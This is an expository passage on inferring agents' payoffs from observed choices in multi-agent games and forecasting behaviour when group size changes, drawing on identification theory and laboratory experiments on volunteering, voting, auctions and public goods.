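If each of the other N − 1 agents in a group of N either uses the bridge or doesn't, their choices can combine in 2^(N−1) ways. The most general payoff function has a separate value for each combination, in every state and for each of the agent's own actions. Adding one more agent to the group doubles the number of combinations, and the payoffs in the smaller group don't constrain those in the larger one.

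A *sum over pairs* treats an agent's payoff as the sum of separate effects, one from each of the other agents. Adding an agent then introduces only one new number, the newcomer's effect, which is unknown unless the newcomer resembles an agent already observed.

If the agents are exchangeable, the payoff is a function f(k) of the number k of other users. Observing groups of five reveals f(0) to f(4) but not f(5), which is needed for groups of six. If f is linear, its intercept and slope determine the payoff for a group of any size. A sum over pairs also reduces to this linear form when everyone has the same effect.

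The payoff can instead depend on the *share* of the others who use the bridge, k/(N − 1). A share always lies between 0 and 1, so forecasts for a larger group never leave the observed range. This makes shares convenient, but it isn't evidence that people care about them.

Finally, several other agents may have a *joint effect*. One slow car on the bridge is easy to overtake, but two side by side block both lanes. The table shows how many numbers an observer must estimate for each state and each of the agent's own actions.

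| Form of the payoff | Group of 5 | Group of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line in the count or the share | 2 | 2 |
| Sum over pairs, with a separate effect for each other agent | 5 | 50 |
| Any function of the count | 5 | 50 |
| Effects of others singly and two at a time | 11 | 1,226 |
| A separate number for every combination | 16 | 563 trillion |

### Count or share

Suppose five people share a facility, and the observer finds that each other user lowers a person's payoff by θ. With k other users, the loss is θk. This equals 4θ × (k/4), where k/4 is the share of the other four people who use the facility. The two formulas agree for every k from 0 to 4, so no data from groups of five can favour one over the other.

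In a group of fifty, if half of the other 49 use the facility, the first formula gives a cost of 24.5θ and the second gives 2θ. Choosing the wrong formula makes the forecast wrong by a factor of about twelve, however precise the estimate of θ.

Sometimes the setting makes clear whether payoffs depend on the number of other users or on their share of the group. A bridge has a fixed width, so the number of cars should matter. If an employer adds parking spaces in proportion to staff, the share of colleagues who drive is more relevant. When the setting doesn't make this clear, the observer needs data from groups of a second size. In groups of nine, each extra user lowers the payoff by θ if the number matters and by θ/2 if the share does.

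The truth may lie between the count formula and the share formula. A simple way to allow for this is to let the cost per user be θ × (4/(N − 1))^a, where a = 0 gives the count formula and a = 1 gives the share formula. Two group sizes are enough to estimate a, but they should be far apart. If the observer knows the cost per user at each size with a standard error of 10%, extrapolating from groups of 5 and 9 to a group of 50 leaves the cost per user uncertain by a factor of about 1.6. With groups of 5 and 20, the factor is about 1.2. A third size would test whether a single exponent fits the data.

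This comparison can mislead if the precision λ changes with group size. We can infer only λ times the cost from choices, so if people choose half as precisely in groups of nine, each extra user will have half the effect on their log-odds, and a cost that depends on the count will look like one that depends on the share. A cost unrelated to other people, such as a toll, can separate the two explanations, because its effect will also halve if λ has halved.

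### Effects that a small group never produces

An effect that requires N other agents cannot occur in a group of N, where each agent has only N − 1 others. For example, suppose a facility lowers a user's payoff by θ for each other user, plus θ/1,000 for every set of five other users. In a group of five, each user has only four others, so the second term is zero. With 24 other users there are 42,504 such sets, so the second term is about 42.5θ, compared with 24θ from the first.

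A less contrived case is a bridge with a queuing lane that holds five cars. A group of five never overfills it, but a sixth car would block the junction behind. Knowing the lane's length would be more useful here than another year of records.

Some effects occur in small groups but may be too weak to notice. If each pair of other users adds a cost of 0.05θ, the pairs add at most 0.3θ to a cost of 4θ in a group of five, but 13.8θ to a cost of 24θ when there are 24 other users. An observer who drops the pair term because it is statistically insignificant in the small group may underestimate the cost in the large one by more than a third.

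### How much the others' behaviour has to vary

An observer who sees only one group size can still learn a lot about the form of the payoff if the other agents behave differently at different times or places. Liu and Lin (2026), in *What Variation Identifies Payoffs in a Dynamic Game?*, work out how much variation is necessary. They consider one player in a game with M states. The observer knows the player's discount factor, the form of the noise and the dynamics, which they call the *transition law*. The rivals' policies and the transition law may differ between sets of observations, but the player's payoff must stay the same.

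One of the observer's two obstacles is potential shaping, which leaves all choices unchanged as long as the transition law stays the same. If the payoff can take any form, the observer needs data from a second transition law to overcome this obstacle. Data in which only the rivals' behaviour changes is not enough.

The other obstacle is that the player's choices, as in a QRE, reflect only her average payoff over what the rivals might do. Suppose a driver uses a road that can be smooth or potholed, and her colleague crosses the bridge with the frequencies shown below. Her feelings about the colleague's choice also change her payoff, by an amount that doesn't depend on what she does. On smooth mornings, the amount is −1 if the colleague stays away and +4 if the colleague crosses. On potholed mornings, it is −4 if the colleague stays away and +6 if the colleague crosses.

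| Period | Colleague crosses, smooth road | Colleague crosses, potholed road | Average feeling, smooth | Average feeling, potholed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 40% | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 60% | 60% | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 40% | 80% | 1 | 4 |

In each of the first two periods, the feelings average out to the same amount in both states. The driver gets that amount whatever she does and whichever state she ends up in, so she makes the same choices she would make without the feelings. Changing how fast the road wears out wouldn't reveal them either. She has a reason to bring about potholed mornings only in the third period, perhaps by using the road more heavily, and the observer can see her do it.

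The number of periods the observer needs follows from counting equations. Let K be the number of unknowns for each state and own action, as in the earlier table. Hidden feelings of this kind can then involve MK numbers. Each pattern of behaviour by the rivals conceals only those feelings whose averages are equal in all M states, which is M − 1 equations. A constant added to every payoff always stays hidden. To rule out everything else, the observer needs at least

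⌈(MK − 1)/(M − 1)⌉

different patterns, where the brackets mean rounding up. For the driver and her colleague, M and K are both 2, so the answer is three.

With four colleagues and a road with three states, K is 5 if each colleague has a separate effect, and the observer needs (15 − 1)/2 = 7 patterns. If every combination of colleagues may matter, K is 16 and the formula gives 23.5, so the observer needs 24 patterns. If only the number of colleagues matters, and its effect is linear, three patterns are enough.

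Liu and Lin prove that this many patterns, together with two transition laws, can identify the payoff up to a constant. In a small example with two states, two actions for the player and two for the rival, the payoff has eight unknowns. Three patterns under one transition law give six independent equations. A second law adds a seventh, so only the constant remains undetermined.

If the payoff has a restricted form, such as a sum over pairs, a single transition law can be enough. Potential shaping usually turns such a payoff into one that breaks the restriction, so the observer can rule out the shaped version. However, the observer may need more patterns. In the case that needed seven, an observer with only one transition law and two actions per driver needs at least ten.

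### Why joint effects are hard to see

The rank of a set of equations shows whether they determine the unknowns uniquely, but not how precisely real data can measure them. Three patterns in which a rival acts with probability 0.500, 0.501 and 0.502 can satisfy the counting rule, even though the differences between them are too small to distinguish from sampling error. Liu and Lin show that this problem is much worse for joint effects.

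Suppose two colleagues independently decide whether to cross the bridge, each crossing half the time at first and 60% of the time later. An effect that depends on one colleague is easy to study because that colleague's behaviour has changed by 10 percentage points. But if a driver cares only whether the two colleagues do the same thing, the relevant probability has risen by just 2 points, from 50% to 0.6² + 0.4² = 52%. If each colleague's frequency had risen only to 51%, this probability would have risen by 0.02 points. Reducing the change in behaviour tenfold therefore makes an individual effect ten times harder to see and this joint effect a hundred times harder.

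In general, if the rivals' frequencies differ between patterns by order η, the part of the payoff that depends jointly on d rivals appears only at order η^d. The rivals act independently given the state, so the probability of a combination is a product, and a purely joint effect appears only when all d factors change. If the colleagues shared a car, how often they act alike could change a lot while each one's own frequency stayed the same. Liu and Lin's model excludes this because each player's private reasons are independent of everyone else's.

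They prove that no design avoids the limit. Adding more patterns within the same narrow range or more transition laws doesn't help. The data required grows like 1/η^(2d), so with a tenth of the variation, an observer needs about 100 times as much data for individual effects and 10,000 times as much for joint effects of two rivals.

This gives a sum over pairs an advantage that isn't apparent from the number of unknowns. The sum contains only individual effects, so d is 1 however many rivals there are. A free function of the count has the same number of unknowns, but in a group of five it can include a joint effect of all four others. With a tenth of the variation, estimating that joint effect takes 100 million times as much data.

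Liu and Lin's simulations of firms entering markets show the same pattern. When a single rival's behaviour varied a lot (η = 0.6), the confidence interval for an effect that depended on the rival was twice as wide as for one that didn't. When it varied little (η = 0.05), the interval was 25 times as wide. With two rivals and η = 0.093, the interval was about 17 times as wide for an individual effect and 3,756 times as wide for a joint one.

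Standard confidence intervals can also be too narrow, because they don't account for error in the estimates of rivals' behaviour. In the simulation with two rivals and 8,000 markets, nominal 95% intervals for effects that depend on rivals contained the true value only about 75 to 78% of the time. Liu and Lin instead test every candidate payoff directly against the data and keep those that pass. With 8,000 markets, the resulting sets contained the true payoffs in at least 95% of the simulations.

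### An airline and its ever-present rival

Liu and Lin also looked at whether real data contain enough variation. They used US records from 2016 to 2019 to study how American Airlines' decision to serve a route depends on Southwest. The sample covers 241 routes between large cities, with 2,204 route-quarter combinations. Southwest was active in 95.4% of these combinations, so they had few chances to observe how American behaves without it.

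To get different patterns of behaviour by Southwest, they divided the data into six groups by period and route length. Much of the apparent variation between groups was noise, because the typical cell contained only eight observations. They tried five ways of dividing the data and defining the states, and in three, Southwest's behaviour varied no more than chance would produce.

When the payoff could depend on Southwest in any way, the equations had rank 42 out of 48, so by that measure the data identify some of Southwest's effects, but they do so very imprecisely. The confidence interval for the best-measured effect was 52.7 logit units wide, where one logit unit is a difference of one in log-odds. American's observed behaviour spanned only 8.9 units, roughly the difference between serving a route 1% of the time and 99% of the time, so the interval is compatible with almost any response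 to Southwest. By a rough calculation, shrinking it to the range of observed behaviour would take about 35 times as much information. The data also could not reject a model in which American ignores Southwest completely.

Liu and Lin present this as a check on the data rather than an estimate of competition between airlines. The six groups also differed in fuel prices and types of route, so American's payoffs may not have been the same in all of them, and the true uncertainty is probably larger. The exercise suggests checking how much the other agents' behaviour varies before estimating anything. For a forecaster with records from small offices, mornings when almost nobody or almost everybody crosses the bridge are more useful than many ordinary ones.

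### Best responses without welfare

When the data identify a player's payoff up to a constant, they also identify her best response to any given behaviour by the others, even under a new transition law. The constant doesn't affect her choices, but it does affect how well off she is. Adding c to the payoff at every step raises her lifetime value by c/(1 − γ), which is 20c when the discount factor γ is 0.95. Liu and Lin conclude that absolute welfare is not identified.

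This becomes a practical problem when the group grows. Suppose everyone in an office of fifty is a little less happy than in an office of five, whatever they do, because the place is noisy. Their choices of road won't reveal this, and we can forecast traffic without knowing it. But a planner deciding how large the office should be does need to know, and would have to look at other behaviour, such as how many people quit.

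Knowing one player's payoff is also not enough to predict how the whole group will behave, because her best response depends on what the others do, and they have their own payoffs.

### Separating concern for others from personal taste

People may care about other people's welfare as well as their actions. A cook who always leaves clean plates by the serving hatch might enjoy tidiness or want to help the waiter. These motives could lead the cook to act differently toward a new colleague who has no use for plates.

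Villin and Dimitrakakis (2026), in *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems*, study this problem in groups of n agents. Each agent has an *intrinsic reward* r_i, which depends on the state and the agent's own action, and an altruism level w_i. The agent acts on the combined reward

R_i = r_i + [w_i/(n − 1)] × Σ r_k

where the sum runs over the other members of the group. An agent with w = 0 is selfish, one with w = 1 gives the others' average reward the same weight as its own, and one with a negative w wants the others to do badly.

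In a single group, the observer cannot in general separate r from w, and potential shaping adds further ambiguity. The solution is to regroup the agents and observe them with new partners. A cook who leaves plates by the hatch out of tidiness will keep doing so with any partner, while a cook who does it to be helpful will change if a new partner wants something else. New partners also behave differently, which changes the dynamics each agent faces.

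Villin and Dimitrakakis prove that an observer can determine every agent's altruism level exactly, and its intrinsic reward up to a constant, after seeing each agent in two groups where the others behave differently enough. "Differently enough" is defined by a rank condition like the one for a single agent in two environments. Three groups are sufficient if there is one more agent than each group holds. With groups of three, for example, agents 1, 2, 3 and 4 could form the groups 123, 234 and 134, so that everyone appears at least twice. The proof assumes that the agents play a QRE with known precision, know each other's rewards and are equally altruistic towards everyone.

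Their preferred method first estimates which policies could have produced the recordings, then favours rewards under which each agent's policy is close to a logit response to what the others actually did. This means the agents don't have to be exactly in equilibrium, and the method doesn't have to solve for an equilibrium for every candidate reward. In the 2025 version of the paper by Villin and Dimitrakakis, it took about 6 minutes on a set of random games, compared with 103 minutes for a more direct method that solves for the QRE.

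The random games had three players, 512 states and four available agents. A second test used a simulated kitchen based on the game Overcooked, in which two of three cooks worked each shift. One cook wanted to deliver soup, one to cook it, and one to do both. All of them were selfish or slightly hostile, with altruism levels between −0.25 and 0. Villin and Dimitrakakis used the inferred rewards to build artificial partners with altruism levels from −8 to 8. They then compared how well a cook did with these partners and with partners built from the true rewards. Random guessing would give an error of 1 in the table.

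| Method | Error in altruism, random games | Error in altruism, kitchen | Error in the cook's outcome, kitchen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred method, several groups | 0.024 | 0.008 | 0.025 |
| Preferred method, one group | 0.352 | 0.076 | 0.330 |
| Direct QRE method, several groups | 0.040 | – | – |
| Direct QRE method, one group | 0.059 | – | – |
| MAMQL, one group | 0.855 | 0.080 | 0.450 |
| Copying the recorded behaviour | – | – | 0.548 |

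All methods received the same total number of recordings, so using several groups helps because the data are more varied. The direct method did surprisingly well with one group, but the simulated agents followed its assumptions exactly. The method was also less reliable in games with four players.

In the kitchen, if an observer fails to separate altruism from taste, an altruistic partner can be unhelpful. With MAMQL, the method from the previous section that averages over the other agents, making the artificial partner more altruistic didn't help the cook and sometimes made things worse, because the partner was working hard towards goals that the cook didn't have.

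These results come from simulations. Villin and Dimitrakakis report that the method struggled when the agents were very noisy or almost perfectly consistent. It also needed a reasonable prior assumption about the size of rewards, and with almost no assumption, its estimates of intrinsic rewards were no better than guesses.

### Concern for the sum or for the average

Every experiment on regrouping kept the group size fixed within each set of games, so the count-or-share problem arises here too. In a group of three, a weight of 1 on the average reward of the other two agents is the same as a weight of ½ on each of their rewards. In a group of fifty, the first rule gives each other agent a weight of 1/49, while the second still gives ½.

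Suppose a driver is deciding whether to join 24 others on a bridge where each extra car delays everyone by 2 minutes. Crossing would delay the others by 48 minutes in total. If the driver cares about the sum, this feels like losing 24 minutes personally and is a strong reason to take the ring road. If the driver cares about the average over all 49 colleagues, it feels like losing 1 minute. Considerate drivers could therefore prevent traffic jams in the first case but would hardly affect them in the second.

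*Giving gifts to groups* (Andreoni, 2007) tested how the value people place on a gift depends on the number of recipients. Each of 120 subjects made 24 decisions about how many tokens to keep and how many to pass on. The number of recipients varied from one to nine, and every recipient got the full value of each token passed. Andreoni assumed that people value a gift of π to each of n recipients at n^b × π. They care about the average gift if b is 0 and the total if b is 1.

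In two of the decisions, subjects had 90 tokens, each worth 10 cents to them if kept or 10 cents to every recipient if passed on. When recipients could not give anything back, subjects passed on an average of 19.9 tokens with one recipient and 29.9 with three. People who cared only about the recipients' average payoff would have passed on the same number in both cases. For the sample as a whole, Andreoni estimated b at 0.68, so doubling the number of recipients makes a gift about 1.6 times as valuable to the giver. Some individuals behaved as if b were 0 or 1, but most were in between.

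Part of what looks like generosity may be noise, since a selfish person who makes mistakes will also give something away. In *Private costs and public benefits*, Goeree, Holt and Laury (2002) estimated altruism and logit noise together, with altruism as a weight on the sum of others' earnings. Their 32 subjects divided 25 tokens between themselves and a group fund. When each contributed token paid 4 cents to the giver and 2 cents to every other member, contributions averaged 6.7 tokens in groups of two and 10.7 in groups of four. Contributions also rose with group size in two of the other three comparisons and fell slightly in the third. Noise alone can't explain the increases, because the cost to the giver was the same in both group sizes. Pure pleasure in giving can't explain them either, because it would make the number of recipients irrelevant, as Anderson, Goeree and Holt (1998) point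 out.

If Andreoni's exponent held in the group of fifty, the driver at the bridge would feel a loss of about 9 minutes, between the 1 minute for the average and the 24 for the sum. But the exponent was estimated with at most nine recipients. Andreoni cites earlier experiments by Isaac, Walker and Williams in which groups of ten were more generous than groups of four when giving was expensive, while groups of 40 and 100 hardly differed. A larger group also contains more people who could help instead. *The asymmetry of altruistic giving when givers outnumber recipients and vice versa* (2019) notes that people give less when givers outnumber recipients, and more when recipients outnumber givers. In an office where everyone both causes and suffers the traffic, the numbers of givers and recipients rise together, so an exponent estimated by varying only the recipients may not apply.

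## Predicting choices in a larger group

The forecast of eight cars for an office of thirty came from keeping the payoffs and the precision λ fixed and solving for the equilibrium again with the new group size N. Researchers have mostly tested this procedure on real people in laboratory games, where they set the payoffs themselves and can run the same game with few people or many.

### One volunteer is enough

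Goeree, Holt and Smith (2017), in *An Experimental Examination of the Volunteer's Dilemma*, studied groups of 2, 3, 6, 9 and 12. Each member decides, without seeing the others' choices, whether to volunteer for a task at a cost of 0.2. If at least one person volunteers, everyone gets a benefit of 1, and additional volunteers don't increase it. If nobody volunteers, everyone gets 0.2. A volunteer therefore always ends up with 0.8.

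Suppose each of the others volunteers with probability p. The chance that none of them does is (1 − p)^(N−1), so someone who holds back gets 1 − 0.8(1 − p)^(N−1) on average. Volunteering is better by

0.8(1 − p)^(N−1) − 0.2

There are Nash equilibria in which one particular person volunteers and the rest hold back, but strangers who can't talk have no way to pick that person. In the equilibrium where everyone behaves alike, each member is indifferent, so this difference is zero and

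p = 1 − 0.25^(1/(N−1))

As expected, people volunteer less often in larger groups. More surprisingly, the task is also more likely to go undone. A member is indifferent between volunteering and holding back only if there is a 25% chance that none of the others volunteers, however many others there are. The chance that nobody volunteers is that 25% times the member's own chance of holding back, which is higher in a larger group.

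In a logit QRE, the same difference in payoffs sets the log-odds of volunteering:

ln(p/(1 − p)) = λ[0.8(1 − p)^(N−1) − 0.2]

*Application*, a book chapter that repeats the analysis on the same data, estimates λ at 11.1, with a standard deviation of 1.2. Goeree, Holt and Smith's estimate was 11.0. The table compares the two equilibria, with λ near 11 for the QRE.

| Group size | Each person volunteers, Nash | Each person volunteers, QRE | Nobody volunteers, Nash | Nobody volunteers, QRE |
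|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 75% | 67% | 6% | 11% |
| 3 | 50% | 50% | 13% | 13% |
| 6 | 24% | 31% | 19% | 11% |
| 9 | 16% | 24% | 21% | 9% |
| 12 | 12% | 20% | 22% | 7% |

Goeree and colleagues had people play the game 20 times. Volunteering fell with group size, as both equilibria predict, but groups without a volunteer became rarer, as only the QRE predicts. Volunteer rates were also closer to 50% on average than the Nash equilibrium predicts. Individuals differed from one another more than a model with identical members allows.

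This is good evidence for noisy choice but weaker evidence for transfer to larger groups. Both estimates of λ used data from all five group sizes, so they show that one value can describe both groups of 2 and groups of 12. A forecaster would have to estimate λ from the small groups alone.

### Small groups that reveal little about precision

Data from groups of three cannot identify λ in this game. If everyone volunteers half the time, the difference in payoffs is 0.8 × 0.25 − 0.2 = 0, so the logit rule gives a probability of one half whatever λ is. Even a million rounds with groups of three would not help predict what groups of twelve will do, though they could refute the model if the volunteering rate settled somewhere other than 50%. This problem comes from the particular payoffs, and an experimenter could avoid it by changing the cost of volunteering.

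Choices in pairs give only a rough estimate of λ. The QRE rate in pairs must lie between 50% and 75%, so all levels of precision, from coin-tossing to perfect maximisation, fall within a range of 25 percentage points. The table shows what a forecaster would conclude from slightly different rates in pairs.

| Volunteering in pairs | Inferred λ | Forecast volunteering, groups of 12 | Forecast chance that nobody volunteers, groups of 12 |
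|---|---|---|---|
| 64% | 6.5 | 25% | 3% |
| 67% | 11 | 20% | 7% |
| 70% | 21 | 16% | 13% |

With 250 independent decisions, the standard error is three percentage points. Sampling error changes the forecast of individual behaviour by only four or five points, but it has a larger effect on the forecast of whether the task gets done, because that forecast multiplies twelve probabilities together. Within two standard errors either way, the chance that nobody volunteers ranges from 1% to 18%, which is most of the range between a reliable group and the Nash prediction.

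Large groups are better for measuring λ. Near the estimated value, one decision in a group of twelve carries more than three times as much information about λ as one decision in a pair. This helps when fitting all group sizes jointly, but it also makes the joint estimate depend heavily on the large groups that a forecaster would want to predict.

A forecaster who can choose which small groups to observe should therefore first calculate how much the predicted rate changes with λ at each group size. Here that would mean skipping groups of three and collecting data from pairs and the largest groups available.

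### Why noise matters more in a crowd

In the volunteer's dilemma, an unnecessary volunteer loses 0.2 regardless of group size. At λ = 11.1, people make a mistake of that size about 10% of the time, so volunteering never falls much below 10%. A group of 100 would have about ten volunteers, whereas the Nash equilibrium gives fewer than two.

Goeree and Holt (2005), in *An Explanation of Anomalous Behavior in Models of Political Participation*, proved that the chance that nobody volunteers goes to zero as the group grows, for any positive amount of noise and not only the logit kind. If it didn't, each person's chance of volunteering would have to shrink towards zero. With noisy choice, that happens only if volunteering becomes infinitely worse than holding back, but it is never worse by more than the cost of volunteering.

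In other games, each person's stake shrinks as the group grows. Suppose that reporting a broken barrier at the office car park saves the staff 60 minutes of waiting in total, shared equally, and takes no time or effort. A driver who cares only about her own time gains 20 minutes in an office of three and 2 minutes in an office of thirty. A perfect maximiser reports the barrier in both offices. With λ = 0.2 per minute, a logit driver reports it 98% of the time in the small office and 60% in the large one. The driver is the same in both offices, but her choices look much noisier in the large one because they have less effect on her own payoff.

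Whether real people behave like this depends on where the noise comes from. If it consists of private reasons, such as a parcel to collect, there is no obvious reason for it to change with the size of the office, and a fixed λ is plausible. If it comes from limited attention, people may stop thinking about choices that hardly matter, and λ would fall with the stakes. λ could also rise if people judge a gain relative to the other gains on offer rather than in minutes.

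Goeree and Holt also proved that in games where a crowd makes joining less attractive, the probability of joining in a QRE always lies between its Nash value and one half. The bridge is such a game. Noise lowers each driver's chance of crossing from 100% to 80% in a group of three, but raises it from 17% to 26% in a group of thirty. So if people use the bridge too little in small groups, an observer should expect them to use it too much in large ones. Goeree and Holt cite an experiment by Fischbacher and Thöni in which one randomly chosen entrant won a prize. Too many people entered, and the excess was greater when there were more potential entrants.

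The result also gives a way to refute the model, because no λ can produce a rate more extreme than the Nash rate or on the opposite side of one half from it.

If a task needs several volunteers, enlarging the group can make each person either more or less likely to contribute. In one of Goeree and Holt's examples, ten people can each pay 1 towards a project that is worth 6 to everyone if enough of them contribute. With λ = 1, people contribute 43% of the time if the project needs three contributors and 27% if it needs eight. Solving the same equations for twenty people gives 31% if three are needed and 46% if eight are. When three are needed, the extra people make it more likely that the project will succeed without a given person's contribution. When eight are needed, they make it more likely that enough others will contribute for that person's contribution to matter. With less noise, such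 a game can have more than one equilibrium. A forecaster would also have to know whether the number of contributors required stays at eight or grows with the group.

### A single decision in groups of up to a hundred

A group that has just grown hasn't had 20 rounds to settle down. In *Yes, I'll do it*, Kopányi-Peuker (2018) had 648 people in Amsterdam and Valencia play the volunteer's dilemma only once, in groups of 3, 15, 39 and about 100. Everyone in a group received €10 if at least one member volunteered and nothing otherwise. Volunteering cost €5 in some groups and €8 in others.

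Kopányi-Peuker compared the results only with the Nash equilibrium, but the same results can also be used to test the full procedure. The volunteer rate in groups of three gives one λ for each cost, and solving the QRE again with that λ gives a forecast for the larger groups.

| Group size | Observed, cost €5 | Forecast from groups of 3 | Observed, cost €8 | Forecast from groups of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
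| 3 | 31% | – | 20% | – |
| 15 | 20% | 6% | 11% | 5% |
| 39 | 23% | 2% | 23% | 3% |
| About 100 | 21% | 1% | 18% | 1% |

The forecasts are far too low. At the lower cost, sampling error could explain this, because the 31% is close to the Nash rate of 29%, where a small change in the rate means a very large change in λ. If the true rate were two standard errors higher, the forecast for the largest group would rise from 1% to 20%, almost exactly the observed rate. Sampling error doesn't explain the gap at the higher cost, where the same adjustment raises the forecast only to 7%, against an observed 18%.

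At the higher cost, the rates in the large groups would fit a λ of about 2 per €10, while the small groups suggest almost 9. People may have thought less carefully in a crowd, but there are other explanations. In a questionnaire afterwards, volunteers agreed most strongly that they had wanted to make sure they earned something. In a group of 100 where a fifth of the members volunteer, the chance that nobody else does is less than one in a billion. If these answers are honest, the volunteers badly misjudged the others, and the assumption that failed was that people correctly anticipate what others will do.

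People may also have volunteered because they wanted to help the group. But this can't explain their choice if they cared only about the result, which was practically certain without them. They would have to enjoy volunteering itself. That enjoyment would be part of the reward, and an observer who saw only groups of three could easily mistake it for noise.

The surplus of volunteers helped the groups. All 16 groups of fifteen or more had at least one volunteer, compared with 67% of the groups of three at the lower cost and 41% at the higher. In the Nash equilibrium, roughly half of the large groups would have no volunteer at the lower cost and four fifths would have none at the higher.

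An earlier one-shot experiment by Franzen had similar results. Franzen asked 203 people, each assigned to one of eight group sizes, whether they would pay 50 to secure 100 for everyone. Goeree and Holt report that 65% volunteered in pairs, 43% in groups of five, 30% in groups of 21 and 35% in groups of 101. The Nash rates fall from 50% in pairs to under 1% in the largest groups. A noisy equilibrium (QRE) can easily explain the rates in the large groups. Strictly speaking, it can't explain the 65% in pairs, because the QRE rate there must be 50%, the same as the Nash rate. But with only about 25 people per group size, that gap is about one and a half standard errors.

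Volunteering declined steadily with group size when people had played the game many times, but not when they played it once. Someone forecasting the first week after an office expands should probably rely more on the one-shot results, while the repeated game is the better guide to the following year.

### Voters in electorates of 3 to 51

Voting is another task that people would like to leave to others, but here a person's influence depends on two groups at once. Levine and Palfrey (2007), in *The Paradox of Voter Participation?*, divided people in a laboratory into two parties of unequal size. If winning is worth 1 and losing 0, a tie was worth 0.5, and each voter drew a private cost of voting between 0 and 0.55. A vote changes the outcome only if it makes or breaks a tie. Calling the probability of that π, the log-odds of voting in a logit QRE are

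λ(π/2 − cost)

As the electorate grows, π shrinks and turnout falls. Levine and Palfrey found this decline in turnout, but people voted less than the Nash equilibrium predicts in small electorates and more in large ones. The logit QRE fitted the data well.

Merlo and Palfrey (2013), in *External Validation of Voter Turnout Models by Concealed Parameter Recovery*, later fitted a QRE to 1,500 of these elections. They left out the 850 elections with three voters, where the smaller party has only one member.

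| Voters | Elections | Observed turnout | Turnout in the fitted QRE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 900 | 44% | 44% |
| 27 | 400 | 34% | 35% |
| 51 | 200 | 33% | 32% |

As in the volunteer's dilemma, the fit used all group sizes at once. The small elections alone would have given little information about λ. In a close contest with nine voters, Nash turnout is about 46%. Noise pulls turnout towards one half, which is only four points away, so lowering λ from 7 to 4 raises turnout by only about one point. In a close contest with 51 voters, where Nash turnout is about 24%, the same change raises it from about 30% to 36%. In Levine and Palfrey's experiment, turnout was 38% in these larger contests and 47% in the close contests with nine voters.

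The precision may not carry over between populations either. Kuo and Wang (2013), in *The Use of Strategy Methods in Experimental Pivotal-Voting Game*, repeated the nine-voter elections with 108 students in Taiwan. The payoffs were the same, but each student named in advance the highest cost at which they would vote. Kuo and Wang estimated a λ of 6, close to the 7 for Levine and Palfrey's data, but the model fit poorly. In close elections, 59% of the smaller party voted, and no amount of noise explains a rate that far above one half.

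Kuo and Wang got a better fit by assuming that members of the smaller party took extra pleasure in winning or tying, worth about 17% of the prize. This would again be a missing part of the reward. They also mention that people may have cared about their whole party. The two explanations could lead to different forecasts for an electorate of 51, because the benefit to the party grows with its size and the pleasure of an upset may not.

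### Recovering payoffs that the experimenter already knows

Merlo and Palfrey also used the elections to test inferred payoffs directly. They treated the highest possible cost of voting as unknown, estimated it together with λ, and compared the estimate with the true value of 0.55. They couldn't have separated the cost from λ using choices alone, but they could do so because they took the value of winning as known.

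They did this for four theories of why people vote:

- In the first, voters care only about their own payoff.
- In the second, they also care about the payoffs of their party.
- In the third, they enjoy the act of voting.
- In the fourth, which Merlo and Palfrey call ethical voting, each person follows the rule that would be best for their party if every member followed it.

| Theory | Estimated highest cost (true value 0.55) | Predicted turnout with 9, 27 and 51 voters | Subsidy needed to raise turnout by 10 points |
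|---|---|---|---|
| Own payoff only | 0.57 | 44%, 35%, 32% | 0.13 |
| Own payoff and party's | 0.59 | 44%, 35%, 32% | 0.13 |
| Pleasure in voting | 0.84 | 44%, 35%, 32% | 0.13 |
| Ethical voting | 5.90 | 44%, 36%, 33% | 1.43 |

All four theories match turnout at all three group sizes to within two percentage points, but the ethical-voter model's estimate of the voting cost is ten times too high. At the true cost, people who follow the best rule for their party would vote far more often than the subjects did, so the model can match the data only by assuming a very high cost. Its likelihood was somewhat lower than the other models', but the error would not have been visible from turnout rates alone.

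The last column shows the consequences of using the wrong payoffs. A government that assumed voters were ethical would pay each voter 1.43 to raise turnout from 37% to 47%. Since the real costs never exceed 0.55, nearly everyone would vote. Yet the model with the wrong payoffs predicted the effect of group size correctly. Agreement across several sizes supports using a model for another size, but it doesn't show that the payoffs are correct or that they will work after some other change.

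More encouragingly, the model in which voters care only about themselves recovered the experiment's true cost to within two standard errors, even though real people made the choices. The estimated concern for the party was very close to zero.

Merlo and Palfrey liken their method to earlier work by Bajari and Hortaçsu (2005), who used experimental *first-price auctions*. In these auctions, everyone submits a sealed bid, and the highest bidder wins and pays that bid. The experimenters had assigned each bidder a value for the item and told them what it was. Bajari and Hortaçsu inferred these values from the bids in auctions with three or six bidders, then compared their estimates with the assigned values.

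Comparing auctions of two sizes can reveal a wrong assumption about bidders even when their true values are unknown. If values are spread evenly between zero and some maximum, a bidder who maximises expected profit bids (N − 1)/N of the value, where N is the number of bidders. An observer who assumes bidders do this estimates values by multiplying bids by 1.5 in auctions with three bidders and by 1.2 in auctions with six. Suppose the bidders are instead cautious and give up some profit for a better chance of winning. Under one common model of such caution, they might bid 80% of the value against two rivals and 91% against five. The observer's estimates would then be 20% too high in the small auctions and 9% too high in the large ones. The experimenter drew values the same way for both sizes, so this difference would show that the observer's assumption is wrong.

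In these auctions, unlike in the volunteer's dilemma, the wrong assumption does less harm in a larger group, because competition pushes bids towards the bidders' values whatever their attitude to risk. An observer with data from six-bidder auctions could predict bids in a twelve-bidder auction quite well without finding out that the bidders were cautious.

### Public goods, where the direction of the effect varies

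In a *public goods game*, people divide tokens between themselves and a common fund, as in Goeree, Holt and Laury's experiment on altruism and noise. A token kept is worth 1 to its owner, and a token in the fund pays a smaller amount m to every member, including the contributor. Contributors therefore lose 1 − m per token whatever the group's size, so noise alone would produce the same contributions in a group of any size.

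In *Cooperation in Small Groups*, Nosenzo, Quercia and Sefton (2013) tested this with 364 students who played ten rounds in fixed groups. They also collected results from earlier experiments that varied only the group size. The table shows the average share of tokens people contributed in three of these studies.

| Experiment | Return m | Contributions by group size |
|---|---|---|
| Nosenzo and colleagues | 0.3 | 11% (4 people), 23% (8) |
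| Nosenzo and colleagues | 0.75 | 72% (2), 55% (3), 65% (4), 49% (8) |
| Isaac, Walker and Williams | 0.3 | 18% (4), 26% (10), 44% (40), 40% (100) |
| Isaac, Walker and Williams | 0.75 | 43% (4), 44% (10), 39% (40), 38% (100) |
| Weimann and others | 0.02 | 11% (60), 13% (100) |
| Weimann and others | 0.04 | 20% (60), 23% (100) |

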